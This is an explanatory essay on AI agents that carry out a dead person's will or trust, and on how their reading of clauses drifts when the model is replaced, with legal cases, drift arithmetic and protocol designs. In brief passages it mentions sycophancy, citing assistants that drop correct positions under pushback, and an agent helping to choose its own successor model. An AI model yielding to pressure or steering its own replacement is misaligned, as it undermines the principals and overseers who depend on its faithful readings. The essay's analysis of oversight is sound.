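# How an AI agent's reading of a dead person's instructions changes when its model is retrained or replaced

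## What an estate agent is and why its readings can change after a death

An estate agent is an AI agent that carries out a dead person's instructions about property, payments or projects. That person is the principal, and the instructions, with the powers and prohibitions attached to them, are the agent's mandate. A mandate might direct the agent to pay school fees, look after an archive or fund research for decades. Over that time, someone will probably replace the agent's language model more than once. The new model may interpret a clause differently even though the text is the same, and the principal is no longer alive to object.

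The agent's reading of a clause is what it takes the clause to require in a given case. Interpretive drift is a change in that reading caused by a change in the agent, while the mandate and the facts stay the same.

So far, such agents exist mostly as designs. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (Hu and Long, 2026) describes one in detail, and its accompanying website lets people draft and rehearse instructions but never activates an agent for anyone who has died. One of the problems the paper leaves open is that the model can drift while nobody can amend the text it interprets. Some of the underlying technology already exists. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) cites Spore.fun, a project launched in 2024 whose AI agents hold their own cryptocurrency wallets and pay for their own computing, which means that software built this way keeps running when its owner dies.

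### The parts of an agent

A language model produces text by repeatedly choosing a likely next word. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) describes an agent as a language model with added resources for planning, memory and tool use. Planning routines break a goal into steps, memory keeps records outside the model, and tools connect the model to outside software such as a search engine or a bank's systems. For an estate agent, the connection to the bank matters most because it lets the agent make payments based on its reading of the dead person's instructions.

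In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) write an agent as A = (M, Σ, P). M is the model, Σ is the set of files loaded alongside it (a role description, memories and standing rules), and P is the protocol, meaning how each task is specified and framed. Replacing the model gives A′ = (M′, Σ, P). They observe that operators typically load the old files onto the new model and assume that the agent will behave as before.

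Two parties make most of the decisions after a death. The provider trains and serves the model. The operator runs the estate agent day to day and chooses its model, settings and standing prompts. The same company may do both.

| Part | What can happen to it after the death | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Model | An update, a retirement, a swap for a cheaper or stronger model | Provider for updates and retirements, operator for swaps |
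| Written instructions | The mandate keeps its wording; the operator's prompt around it may change | Operator |
| Stored memory | Each new case adds to it; someone may trim or summarise it | Operator, and the agent through its own work |
| Settings | More or less randomness, more or less time to reason, different tools | Operator, within the provider's limits and defaults |

The principal's death therefore fixes rather little about the agent. Even if the operator never changes the model, the agent's memory will grow, and memory alone can change its conduct. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) describes a simulated society in which researchers transplanted memories between an agent with a strongly authoritarian persona and agents with other personas, in twenty pairings. They concluded that accumulated experience alone was enough to change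 an agent's measured behaviour. They measured it with personality tests, which are very different from decisions about paying out of a trust, and the persona had shaped the memories in the first place. Still, an estate agent that has dealt with one quarrelsome family for fifteen years has a memory that its principal never saw.

### Why the instructions need a will or a trust

The ordinary legal concept of an agent does not cover someone acting for a dead person. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an influential summary of US common law, defines an agent as someone who acts on a principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control. A dead person cannot control an agent, so the principal's death ends the agent's actual authority once the agent has notice of it.

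A power of attorney, the usual document for letting someone else sign and pay, follows the same rule. Under the Utah Code's *Termination of power of attorney or agent's authority* (2024), it ends when the principal dies, although an act done in good faith by someone who did not know of the death still binds the principal's successors. The Michigan Supreme Court reasoned in *In re Est of Eugene T Capuzzi MD* (2004) that the death does not undo an action the agent had already completed, because that action needs no further authority from the agent. The one real exception is a power given as security, such as one a lender might hold to ensure repayment, which can outlive its creator if the duty it secures does. A power given only out of a wish to help one's grandchildren does not qualify, because it secures no such duty.

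None of this switches off the software. In *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, Bucci, Caballero and Karp warn that agents go on acting under the last valid grant until they are told to stop. They propose that each action depend on a signal, checked at that moment, showing whether the person behind the agent can still authorise or revoke it. The signal has five states (normal, temporarily unavailable, impaired, unresponsive and permanently incapacitated), none of which is specific to death.

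Instructions meant to last therefore belong in a will or a trust. *Code as Counselor* (Speirs, 2025) treats trusts as a valid alternative to a will for passing on property. In a trust, one person (the settlor) places property with another (the trustee), who has legal duties to hold and manage it for others. The trustee's powers come from the trust, so they do not end when the settlor dies, and a court can enforce the trustee's duties.

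Kolt reports an apparent consensus that AI agents cannot be agents in the common-law sense, though some scholars disagree. The Restatement treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, but qualifies this with the words "at present". On the prevailing view, an estate agent is a tool that a human or corporate trustee uses, and the trustee is responsible for what it does. Whether software could ever be the trustee is a separate question.

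### One clause and three requests

Suppose a grandmother's trust contains the clause "pay for the education of my grandchildren" and nothing else on the subject. After her death, the trustee leaves routine decisions to an estate agent. One grandchild asks for university fees. Another wants a twelve-week coding course run by a private company, and a third proposes a year of travel in South America that begins with a month at a language school.

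An earlier model might take "education" to mean study towards a recognised qualification. It would pay for the degree and refuse the rest. Its replacement might take the word to mean organised learning that prepares someone for work or adult life. It would pay for the degree, the coding course and the language school, but not the flights.

A lawyer could defend either model's reading. A ready-made will form in the Wisconsin Statutes defines education to include college, vocational and other studies after high school, with reasonably related living expenses, which would easily cover the coding course. The New Hampshire Supreme Court (1951) went further and upheld a trustee's decision to buy a boy a car because he needed it to commute to the one school that had held his interest. But the will in *In re the Estate of Besso* listed the institutions it covered, including technical and art schools.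 Since a principal can include such places explicitly, a strict reader could count the grandmother's silence against the coding course. In *In re the Estate of King*, a New York court warned against both restricting the word "education" unreasonably and stretching it too far, which doesn't settle borderline cases.

Lawyers also disagree about how firmly a stated purpose binds. Wilde, a law professor who discusses an English will trust for a daughter's education, finds that views on such trusts vary widely. Wilde thinks the purpose generally binds as long as someone can still carry it out. Two models could also disagree about this, for instance about what to do with money left after the last grandchild has graduated.

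Judges have disagreed about a clause very close to the grandmother's. In 1969 the Supreme Court of Wisconsin decided *In Re Trust of Salimes*, which concerned a trust set up to help grandchildren with higher education. One grandson wanted to leave a state university, which cost $1,000 a year, for an art school that cost $1,956. The trustee refused, citing his improving grades. Three judges held that the trustee had discretion only over how much the grandson needed and how much the trust could afford. Three others held that the trustee's discretion also covered the choice of school, but that this refusal was unreasonable. The seventh would have let the refusal stand.

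The court ordered payment by six to one but split four to three on how to read the trust, with the majority favouring a trustee who may choose the school. Readers can agree on a payment while holding incompatible readings, and the disagreement shows only in a case where those readings lead to different results, such as a better-reasoned refusal. If someone checks an estate agent after a change of model using university fees, the check will not distinguish the two imaginary models above.

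### Drift, noise, adaptation and correction

The agent might refuse the coding course in 2031 and then, after the provider updates the model, approve the same course for a younger cousin in 2033. The update is only one possible explanation for the different decisions.

One reason a reading can change is random variation. Most models choose each next word partly at random, so the same model with the same files can decide the same request differently on another day. Kang and colleagues call this replication variance and measure it by running an unchanged agent twice. It can be large in borderline cases. A model that approves the coding course in 30% of runs will give different decisions in 42% of pairs of runs (2 × 0.3 × 0.7). So one refusal followed by one approval is weak evidence that the agent has changed.

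The facts may also have changed. Perhaps by 2033 employers treat the course certificate much as they once treated a degree. An agent that takes this into account is adapting, and the grandmother might well have wanted it to. We can check by giving the 2033 request to the 2031 model several times. If the old model also approves it, the new facts explain the difference, but if it keeps refusing, the change of model explains it. This test only works while the old model can still be run.

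The comparison that Kang and colleagues propose handles both problems. It keeps the files and tasks fixed, replaces the model, and counts as drift only the difference that exceeds replication variance. For an estate, though, this procedure can't rule out that the new model is right. A correction and drift both result from the change of model, and they differ in whether the new reading is closer to what the principal meant. The experiment could check this because every scenario had a labelled correct choice. The education clause has no such label, and the principal, who could have supplied one, is dead.

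AHBL's *Good Intentions, Unclear Outcomes* describes a recent Canadian case, Re RM Plasterer Education Trust, in which a judge used what was known of a grandmother to interpret the trust she had set up for her descendants' schooling. The trust covered tuition and "other direct program attendance fees" but excluded food and accommodation. When a great-granddaughter won a place as a boarder at a private school, the trustees concluded that they could pay only what a day pupil would cost, then asked the court. The judge found the wording ambiguous, partly because many schools charge a single all-inclusive fee. Five of the grandmother's six children had boarded. She had said that boarding encouraged independence, and had helped pay for it. She had also said that parents should cover a university student's room and board. The judge concluded that the exclusion applied to university-level costs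 and that the trust could pay for boarding school.

If a new model had moved an estate agent from the trustees' reading to the judge's, the change would have looked like a mistake to an observer who had only the trust deed, because the deed contained an express exclusion, but like a correction to one who also knew the family history. That history also allows a third reading. Hull & Hull's *The Importance of Clarity* (2026) reports that the grandmother told her trustees she wanted to cover programme costs but no additional expenses, unless financial hardship over those expenses would keep someone from attending. A reader who gave that remark the most weight might have applied a hardship test to school and university alike.

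Newer models are generally more capable, so it is reasonable to trust them more to avoid mistakes such as overlooking a letter in the file or misreading a proviso. But if both models have taken in everything the principal left behind and still differ over whether a coding course is education, greater skill does not reveal what she would have said. It may only help the newer model argue more persuasively for whichever reading it happens to give.

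### What the missing objection costs

While the principal is alive, she can correct most of these problems. She sees a refused payment and says that she meant coding courses too, which gives the agent a new instruction. Economists would call her original clause an incomplete contract, because it can't cover every contingency and someone has to fill the gaps. Hu and Fangting argue that the principal fills them for an AI agent, and that her death removes both the monitoring that would detect drift and the correction that would repair it, so drift compounds. Their argument is part of a speculative design, and they give no measurements. A simple calculation gives a rough sense of the size of the effect.

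Take one yes-or-no reading, such as whether the clause covers the coding course. Let each replacement of the model flip the reading with probability d, independently of earlier flips. If pₙ is the chance that the agent agrees with its original reading after n replacements, then

pₙ₊₁ = (1 − d)pₙ + d(1 − pₙ),

because the agent agrees next time either by agreeing now and not flipping, or by disagreeing now and flipping back. Starting from p₀ = 1, this gives

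pₙ = (1 + (1 − 2d)ⁿ) / 2.

With d = 0.05, each replacement looks safe on its own, with a 95% chance of keeping the same reading. After ten replacements, the chance that the current reading matches the original is about 67%, and after twenty it is 56%. With more replacements it approaches 50%, where knowing the original reading doesn't help predict the current one.

For comparison, if a living principal notices and reverses half of all wrong readings before the next replacement, agreement settles at about 95%, however many times the model is replaced. She therefore does not have to be very attentive. Heirs or a court can take over part of this role, but they can only argue about what she meant, and heirs often have a financial interest in the answer.

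These figures are all illustrative. Nobody has measured d for an estate clause, and it surely differs between requests, being close to zero for the degree and much higher for the year of travel. Successive models also share training data and methods, so their flips are unlikely to be independent. The formula measures agreement with the original reading, which may itself have been wrong.

The assumption that flips go equally often in both directions is especially doubtful. An operator that charges a percentage of the money it manages earns more when the agent refuses requests. Without tampering with anything, it can choose the candidate model whose decisions suit it and cite cost or speed as the reason. A provider's incentives may instead favor granting requests. Kang and colleagues cite earlier findings that assistants trained on human feedback drop correct positions under mild pushback.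 In an estate, the person pushing back is a living grandchild who wants the money, and the dead principal cannot rate the agent's answers.

Suppose the original reading was to pay for the coding course, and a replacement turns a yes into a no with probability 0.09 but a no into a yes with probability 0.01. The average of the two probabilities is still 0.05.

| Replacements | Flips equally likely both ways | Same, but a living principal reverses half the wrong readings | Flips lean away from the original reading |
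|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 98% | 91% |
| 5 | 80% | 96% | 63% |
| 10 | 67% | 95% | 41% |
| 20 | 56% | 95% | 21% |

*Chance that the agent still agrees with its original reading*

With the lean, agreement falls towards 10%, well below the 50% expected from a coin toss. If a is the probability of flipping away from the original reading and b is the probability of flipping back, agreement tends towards b/(a + b). Across many clauses, random flips might roughly cancel out in the total the trust spends, but leaning flips add up in favour of whoever gains from them. The lean can also run towards the original reading. With the two probabilities swapped, the agent still agrees with its first reading 93% of the time after ten replacements, whether or not that reading was right.

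## The proposal for an AI trustee trained on the settlor

Estate lawyers proposed artificial trustees well before chatbots became common. In *The Virtual Clone Trustee*, published in the magazine Trusts & Estates in September 2012, Kestenbaum, O'Reilly and Weiner asked readers to imagine a clone of a client that had the same values, made the same decisions and could live forever. They thought such a clone would make a perfect trustee, and that a virtual version was closer than most people realised.

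Blum, a Texas estate lawyer, describes the method in *Alternatives to the Virtual Clone Trustee*. The lawyers proposing it would gather data on a client through the Rorschach inkblot test, the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator (which sorts people into types) and the NEO Five-Factor Inventory (which scores five broad traits). They would also observe the client's daily behaviour, and predictive software would then decide as the client would have. Blum responded with ten tips for helping human trustees instead. Personality scores give little guidance on how to read a trust. Two grandmothers with identical scores could easily disagree about whether a coding course is education, so much of the answer would come from the software's own assumptions.

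In May 2025, Murphy and Hirsch, partners at the US law firm McGuireWoods, proposed a richer version, the settlor-trained AI trustee, in the same magazine. *Could Artificial Intelligence Allow Settlors to Guide and Control Trusts Forever?* (Murphy, 2025) lists emails, texts, social media posts, journals and the settlor's answers to hypothetical scenarios as possible training material. Trustees could then ask the program what the settlor would have wanted, instead of guessing as the trustees and courts did in the Buck and Pulitzer cases.

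"Trained" could mean that the operator fine-tunes a model on the grandmother's papers, which would put what it learned about her into the weights. A replacement model would need the same training, with nobody alive to confirm that the result was right. It could also mean that the operator leaves the weights unchanged and loads her papers as files. The papers would survive a change of model, but the new model might weigh a remark in a 2019 email differently.

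Murphy covers tax, privacy, new AI laws and whether the dead should control the living, but not what happens when someone retrains, updates or replaces the model. The summary of the magazine article by McGuireWoods lists estate tax, asset protection, fiduciary duty, agency and privacy as the issues and does not mention model changes either. The omission is serious because the proposed guidance might last for generations.

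The proposal does suggest a test, though. The grandmother could answer fifty hypothetical questions about courses and trips and keep twenty of the answers out of the training material. Her trustee could then put those twenty questions to each new model and compare its answers with hers. The test would be crude, since a fall from 18 matching answers to 16 could easily be chance, but the correct answers would at least have come from her.

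### Why the software needs a company around it

Murphy writes that it seems an AI program cannot legally be a trustee. Most US states allow only individuals and certain entities, such as banks and trust companies, to serve. Software is not a legal person, so a beneficiary cannot sue it. In Ontario, according to Hull & Hull's *Robo-Executor*, an AI system also falls outside the statutory definition of a person and cannot swear an affidavit, assume liability or answer questions under oath.

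Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have banned AI personhood by statute. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) argues that these laws have little immediate effect, because AI systems had no legal rights to lose, and that they mainly stop judges from recognising such rights later.

Murphy and Hirsch suggest getting round the bar with a limited liability company (LLC), a legal entity whose owners, called members, can set most of its internal rules in an operating agreement. Applied to the grandmother's trust, it would work like this:

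1. The grandmother forms an LLC and names it as trustee. The LLC is a legal person, so it can hold the money, sign contracts and be sued.
2. A human becomes the LLC's manager.
3. The operating agreement requires the manager to follow the directions of the AI.
4. After her death, a grandchild asks for the coding-course fees. The manager passes the request to the AI, receives a direction to pay or refuse, and carries it out in the LLC's name.

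The third step has some support in company law. Bayern (2019) argues in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* that an operating agreement can make rights or duties depend on a program's output, much as some businesses already pay their owners by formulas that only software calculates. The first step needs more care, because the LLC must qualify as a trustee under state law, and an ordinary LLC is neither a bank nor a trust company.

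An Ohio bill introduced in September 2025 could also threaten the arrangement. It would void any attempt to make an AI system an officer or manager of a legal entity, or to give it a similar role, according to Strohacker's (2025) *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*. The LLC's manager is human, but a court might decide that an AI whose orders the manager must follow has a "similar role". The four laws already in force don't settle whether software can run a company, according to AI Frontiers.

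Murphy mentions the LLC's manager but not its members, who matter a great deal once the model needs replacing. Bayern notes that members can amend an operating agreement, so if the grandchildren inherit the membership, they could rewrite the clause that identifies the AI and pick a model that reads "education" generously.

One way to keep the heirs from tampering with the operating agreement is for the LLC to have no members. Under a uniform law that more than twenty states have used as the basis for their own, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member, but Bayern argues that the operating agreement can remove that rule. However, unless the agreement gave someone else the power to amend it, nobody could approve a replacement when the provider retired the model.

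Much therefore depends on how the agreement defines the AI that the manager must obey. If it names one version, the manager has nothing to follow once that version disappears. If it refers to whatever version is current, the provider can change which model interprets the trust with a routine update, perhaps without knowing that the trust exists. The agreement could also require a named person to approve each successor. That would at least make the choice of model deliberate, though the agreement would still need to state what the person should check and who takes over when they die.

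### Weaker roles for the same program

The LLC with an obedient manager gives the AI more power than most of the arrangements Murphy describes. The AI could instead act as a trust director or trust protector, someone other than the trustee whom the trust document empowers to direct or supervise the trustee. It could also share decisions with human co-trustees, or only advise them, as what Murphy calls a "living letter of wishes".

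Software would also have to act through a company to be a trust director, at least under the Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Directed Trust Act* (2017), a model law for states to adopt. The act requires a director to be a "person", meaning an individual or a legal entity, and generally gives the director a trustee's duties. The trustee must take reasonable steps to carry out the director's instructions and must refuse only when obeying would be wilful misconduct. Paying for a coding course, or declining to, would hardly ever be wilful misconduct. A trustee who has reasonable doubt about this duty may ask a court for instructions.

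The act also makes a changed reading easy to miss. Unless the trust document provides otherwise, the trustee has no duty to monitor the director or to tell beneficiaries that it would have decided differently. The trustee and director must give each other information reasonably related to both their roles. A change of model arguably counts as such information, but the act dates from 2017 and does not mention models. A settlor could remove the doubt with one sentence in the trust document requiring the director to report every change of model.

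A human co-trustee also has to consider the same request. The co-trustee may remember that the program refused a similar course two years earlier and, if the trust requires both trustees to agree, can withhold agreement. This protection depends on the co-trustee staying in office, because a successor who arrives in the same year as the new model will not remember the old readings.

An ordinary letter of wishes is a settlor's written, non-binding guidance on how to use the discretion that a trust gives. WealthCounsel's *Letters of Wishes* reports that New Hampshire and Delaware have statutes on such letters, and that Delaware's requires the letter to be delivered to the trustee. The wording is fixed from then on, whereas a living letter is a program that writes a fresh answer to each question, and a new model may answer differently. The trustee remains free to ignore the answers, which makes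 this the safest role legally. But a trustee who saves no copies of them could follow advice that has been reversed without noticing the change.

| Role of the AI | Who may approve a new model | Who would notice a changed reading | Who could refuse to act on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directs an LLC that is the trustee | Whoever the operating agreement names; otherwise the members, by amending it | The manager, if they compare decisions over time | The manager, only if the agreement or trust law allows it |
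| Directs the trustee through a company that is trust director | The company, under its own rules | The company; the trustee need not look | The trustee, in cases of wilful misconduct |
| Shares decisions with a human co-trustee | Whoever controls the AI's side, unless the trust gives the co-trustee a say | The co-trustee, when dealing with similar requests | The co-trustee, if the trust requires their agreement |
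| Advises a human trustee | The trustee, if the trustee runs the program | The trustee, if they keep earlier answers | The trustee |

*The approval column assumes that somebody gets to choose. A provider that updates a hosted model may give none of these people a choice.*

Tax considerations favour the lower rows of the table. Murphy warns that if the settlor keeps too much control through the AI, the trust's property may count as part of the taxable estate, or the trust may fail to protect it from creditors. The arrangement that most firmly carries out the settlor's wishes is also the most open to the argument that the settlor kept too much control.

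### Whether a human in the loop is enough

The main objection to all but the weakest of these roles is that a trustee's discretion requires human judgment. Brown argues this under English law in *AI and trusteeship*. Trustees may delegate some functions, but Brown argues that the law assumes the delegate is a legal person who can bear responsibility. On this view, AI can keep records, calculate shares and flag problems, but a human must decide when to pay and whether a payment reflects the settlor's intentions.

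By contrast, Reyes (2024) holds in *Trust Law and AI* that AI should be able to serve as an acceptable trustee of an express trust, one that someone sets up deliberately. Brown reports that Reyes would have human protectors assist the AI and would handle programming errors through contractual remedies. Brown replies that neither measure gives software legal personality or relieves trustees of their own duties.

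Brown argues partly that AI can't yet make some of the decisions trustees face. One of his examples is an English case about a company that owned a hotel in Torquay. A widow was entitled to 46/80ths of the trust's shares, and after her death the heir to her estate asked for the shares themselves. Because a controlling stake carries a premium, the heir would have received more than 46/80ths of the value, so the trustees had to sell the shares on the open market. Brown's claim that AI can't make this kind of decision seems doubtful now, since a capable model can explain why a controlling stake is worth more. His point about responsibility is harder to answer, because a beneficiary who loses money through a model's reasoning needs a person or company to hold to account, however good the reasoning was.

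Murphy replies that the LLC's manager provides a "human in the loop", a safeguard against the AI's errors and hallucinations (confident statements with no basis in fact). But the operating agreement requires the manager to follow the AI. How much protection the manager provides depends on which of three versions of the agreement the settlor signs.

In the strictest version, the manager must always obey the AI. Bayern asks what difference a human makes when a contract prevents them from changing anything, and the human makes no difference to how a clause is read. The company answers for its decisions in court, but no human has judged whether the coding course counts as education.

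An English case suggests that a court might not accept such decisions. In *Turner v Turner* (1983), trustees had for years signed every document their solicitors put in front of them, without realising that they had any discretion. The judge held that the decisions were void because the trustees had never considered them. The law report published by ICLR classifies the case under trustees who exercise a power at the settlor's direction, which is close to what a settlor-trained AI is for. The comparison is imperfect because a manager who agreed to obey an AI knows what they gave up, and the LLC's lawyers could argue that the company considered the request through the program. No court appears to have ruled on that argument.

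A more cautious settlor would let the manager override clear errors, such as a payment to a school that doesn't exist or a fee with an extra zero. The manager still couldn't correct most interpretive drift, because neither refusing the coding course nor later approving it looks like a clear error. To do that, the manager would need the power to stop a payment because the AI's reading of the instructions has changed, and access to the earlier decisions for comparison.

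The third version lets the manager refuse whenever they disagree. This makes Brown's objection much weaker, because a human makes the decision. But it also makes the AI an adviser, and the manager's own view of "education" counts for more than the one the grandmother trained into the program. Murphy and Hirsch seem aware of this tension. They recommend an appropriate balance between the program and human oversight, and end by asking whether anyone should set up such a trustee at all.

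US investment law offers a partial model for that balance. Under the widely adopted Uniform Prudent Investor Act, trustees may delegate investment decisions if they choose the agent carefully, set limits and keep checking the agent's work. Palkowski's *From Prudent Man to Prudent Machine* argues that the agent could be an AI system, provided the trustee can still intervene, and that the trustee's checks include reviewing "system updates, model changes, and performance anomalies". The act covers investing, not the interpretation of an education clause, but a settlor could write the same duty to review into the trust document. That duty would fit poorly with an obedient manager, who would have to review each new model and then follow it whatever the review found.

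Even a human with full power to refuse may seldom use it. Erskine (2026), in *The Fiduciary Vacuum*, argues that automation bias, the tendency to defer to automated systems even when they are wrong, grows when nobody faces consequences for careless checking. He describes a hypothetical trust that he considers lawful in several US states. A director who owes no fiduciary duties lets an AI platform move the trust's investments, the trustee is excused for following the director, and the beneficiaries do not know that the trust exists. A director under the uniform act would owe a trustee's duties, so the scenario depends on more permissive state laws. In such a trust, a new model could change how the family's money is spent without the knowledge of the beneficiaries, who have the most reason to object.

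## The Afterlife Delegation Protocol: a fixed will read by replaceable models

In every role that Murphy describes for a settlor-trained AI, a company or a human trustee stands between the program and the money. The Afterlife Delegation Protocol, which Hu and Long published in August 2026, removes that intermediary. The software holds the funds itself, and once it is active, no relative, court or company can rewrite its instructions.

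The protocol is speculative, and Hu and Long have never activated a will under it. They wrote it in the format of a technical standard for Ethereum, a public blockchain (a ledger that many independent computers keep so that no single party can alter past entries). It builds on four other standards, all of them drafts.

### From interview to activation

To create a will, a person first has a long interview with an AI, which asks what the agent may say, whom it may pay, what it must refuse, how long it should run and what may end it. The AI also looks for contradictions, such as forbidding the agent to use money but giving it duties that cost money. The person can log in again weeks later and change the will, and the system keeps each revision as a signed version. In a simulation, they talk to their agent as if they had died and watch it deal with a grieving relative, an impostor and an unforeseen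 request. Clauses that fail go back into the next interview.

This would help the grandmother a good deal. She could watch the agent refuse the coding course, then add a line about private courses. But the rehearsal runs on a model that exists while she is alive. If that model happens to read a vague clause the way she meant it, she may not notice that the clause is vague, and a later model may read it differently. Rehearsing the same will on several quite different models would catch some of these vague clauses.

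The second stage is proof of death. Anyone who puts down a deposit may file a claim that the principal has died. Evidence can come from official registries, human witnesses or how long the principal has failed to check in, and stronger evidence shortens the period for challenges. Any authenticated sign of life cancels the claim, and the claimant loses the deposit. Hu and Long concede that this system will eventually declare some missing but living people dead, and that money payable on death creates a financial motive to kill the principal.

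At activation, the will can no longer be changed and the money passes to the agent, not to an heir. The agent then repeatedly reads the will, works out what it requires, looks at the circumstances, acts and records what it did. It pays for its own computing and spends no more than its endowment earns. If income falls, it cuts back in stages until it is dormant. Only a method that the principal approved in the will, such as a vote of descendants or a court's attestation, can terminate it.

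### What the records can prove

Hu and Long separate three parts of the agent. The core will holds the signed instructions, values, permissions and prohibitions, and nobody can change it after the person dies. The operational memory grows with each case. The model interprets both, and newer models may replace it.

Cryptography protects the will and the memory. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and changing one letter of the text gives a different fingerprint. *ERC-8350*, the draft memory standard that the protocol uses, dates from July 2026 and links these fingerprints in a chain. Leaving out a constant, the rule is

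sₙ = H(sₙ₋₁, tₙ),

where H is the hash function, tₙ is the fingerprint of the new entry and sₙ is the fingerprint of the whole history up to that entry. The registry accepts entry n only if it directly follows entry n − 1 and cites sₙ₋₁. If someone removed the 2031 refusal of the coding course, the later fingerprints would no longer match. Nor could an operator keep two contradictory histories under one identity.

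The draft acknowledges that only fingerprints go on the blockchain, so the text behind them can still disappear. For example, an operator could lose the reasons for the 2031 refusal, and the ledger would show only that an entry once existed. The draft also acknowledges that a valid entry does not prove that its content is true or that the model ran correctly.

Hu and Long want the chain to record the death as a change in who may authorise new entries. A reviewer who checked the public test network found that no such handover had ever happened there, and the draft's author responded by writing tests for one.

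In attested computing, a sealed area of a processor runs a program and signs a statement identifying it. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* argues that this statement is only as reliable as the physical protection of the machine. In Hu and Long's design, the model runs inside the sealed area, so a provider cannot silently update it the way it could update a model on its own servers. If an estate agent called a hosted model instead, the attestation would cover only the software making the call, unless the provider also attested its own machines.

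Contributors to the discussion of *ERC-8350* also suggest recording in the memory chain who switched the agent to a newer model version, when and why. The grandchildren could then see that the model changed between the refusal in 2031 and the approval in 2033. They would still have to find out whether the new model caused the different decision.

| What a grandchild might ask | What the records can show |
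|---|---|
| Did someone alter the will? | Yes or no, by comparing fingerprints |
| Did someone delete an earlier decision? | That an entry existed, though perhaps not what it said |
| Did the model change? | Yes or no, if the model runs in attested hardware or the agent logs each switch |
| Does the new model read "education" as she meant it? | Nothing |

Signatures meant to last for generations also need renewing under newer methods before the old ones become breakable.

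### Whether it remains the same agent

Hu and Long argue that separating the will, the memory and the model keeps a changing agent from becoming a different one without anyone noticing. The agent can find new ways of working, but it acts with authority only while others can hold it to the signed will. Yet they list model drift as an unsolved problem.

We can write a reading as r = M(W, K, x), where M is the model, W the will, K the memory and x the request. The protocol fixes W but lets K grow and M change, so r can change too. Hu and Long describe the model as constrained by the will, but the constraint depends on how the model reads the will. If a new model reads "education" as including the coding course, it will use the same reading when it checks its payment against the will, and so find that the payment complies.

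Their claim holds in a weaker sense. A fixed will gives other people a standard by which to judge the agent, and no later version can justify a payment with an instruction the principal never signed. But those people can do little with their judgment, because none of the protocol's core functions corrects a reading. The functions create, revise and revoke a will, attest a death, and activate, fund and terminate an agent. A family that thinks the agent is wrong about one coding course can either try to end the whole arrangement or accept the decision.

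The choice of the next model is also a weak point. The agent's cycle includes upgrading, so unless the will says otherwise, the current model may help choose its own successor. Because the agent pays for its computing, a fall in income would push it towards a cheaper model, even one that reads the will less well. If the agent goes dormant because its operator has disappeared, anyone who holds its memories can revive it on freshly attested hardware and collect a bounty. After thirty years of dormancy, it might restart on a model many generations newer, and nobody would have seen its readings change gradually.

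Another draft standard, *ERC-8181*, bases an agent's identity on its accumulated experience, including its memories, relationships and work. An agent therefore survives a change of model if its memory is carried over. Hu and Long instead treat it as the same agent as long as it is governed by its will. The agents of 2031 and 2033 could pass both tests and still give two cousins different answers about the same course, so deciding whether they are the same agent does little to help an estate.

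Some clauses need little interpretation. Ordinary program code can enforce a limit of $20,000 a year for each grandchild, whichever model is in use. *ERC-8370*, a proposal for mandates that pass from one agent to another, relies on such limits and concedes that it "governs money and identity, not thought". The limits cap how much money can be spent under a changed reading, but they don't help a model interpret the clause "pay for the education of my grandchildren", because the grandmother deliberately left the details to someone's judgment.

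### What a drift policy could say

One of the interview topics is a "drift policy for future models". Hu and Long name it without giving a sample clause, and none of the four early observations they report concerns it. The idea is still the most useful part of the design for this problem, because it asks the principal about model changes while she can still answer. A policy for the grandmother's will might run like this:

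1. Keep the model in use at my death for as long as anyone can run it safely. Do not replace it to save money.
2. Before a new model makes any payment, ask it the hundred questions I answered and sealed during my life. Reject it if it departs from my answers more than ten times.
3. If the old and new models disagree about a request, follow the old reading until my daughter, or the person she names to succeed her, decides.
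4. New facts, such as a new kind of school, may change a decision. A new model alone may not.
5. Tell every grandchild about each replacement and each disagreement.
6. If no model passes, pay university fees only and hand the rest to the human trustee named below.

The reliability of the test in the second rule depends on the number of questions and the number of misses permitted. Suppose an unchanged model misses 5% of her answers through random variation, a drifted model misses 20%, and misses are independent. With twenty questions and two permitted misses, the test would wrongly reject the unchanged model about 8% of the time and pass the drifted one about 21% of the time. With a hundred questions and ten permitted misses, each error rate falls to about 1%. Requiring a perfect score would be a mistake because the unchanged model would fail a twenty-question test 64% of the time.

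A fingerprint of the sealed answers, recorded before her death, would later prove that nobody had altered them. Keeping them secret is harder, because once someone has run the test, the answers may end up in the agent's memory, where the next model could copy them. She could divide the hundred questions into five batches, one for each replacement, but each test would then have only twenty questions and the higher error rates would return.

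The third rule also has a drawback, because it protects the original reading even when the new model's reading is closer to what she meant, just as the judge in the Plasterer case arguably understood that grandmother better than her trustees did. Letting the daughter decide allows a correction, but it means trusting someone whose own children may be asking for the money.

A model also has to interpret the policy itself. A rule against "material" changes would leave a new model to decide whether its own differences were material. Rules based on counts, names and deadlines require less judgment, but the fourth rule still requires it because new facts and new models often arrive in the same year.

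### Static and evolving ghosts

Estate agents belong to a wider family of AI agents that Morris and Brubaker (2024) call generative ghosts. These agents represent a dead person and can produce new content, and perhaps act in the world, as well as repeat what the person left behind. *Generative Ghosts* classifies them along seven dimensions, including whether they are static or evolving.

A static ghost develops no new interests, skills or other characteristics after the person's death. An evolving ghost can develop them, and may come to differ substantially from the person. In the paper's example, parents create a ghost of a dead child. The static version would speak as a young child forever, while the evolving version might grow up. The designer can also choose whether a ghost learns of later events, such as a wedding or an election.

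Hu and Long class their own agent as evolving, but this is only partly right because they keep its will as static as they can. The distinction between static and evolving also overlooks model replacement, the change that matters most here. Morris and Brubaker discuss ageing, newly found material about the person and news of the world as ways a ghost might change, but they don't discuss replacing its model. Even a ghost designed to be static could answer differently after that. They also warn that an obsolete ghost may no longer run on future systems, so refusing every replacement isn't a lasting solution either. They call the loss of a ghost a "second death" for the mourners.

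One early example is nearly static. The futurist Ray Kurzweil built a chatbot of his father, Fred, that replies only with exact quotations from the papers Fred left. New software might pick a different quotation, but it couldn't invent one. An estate agent built this way would be safe but nearly useless, because it couldn't say anything about coding courses unless the grandmother's papers contained a sentence about them.

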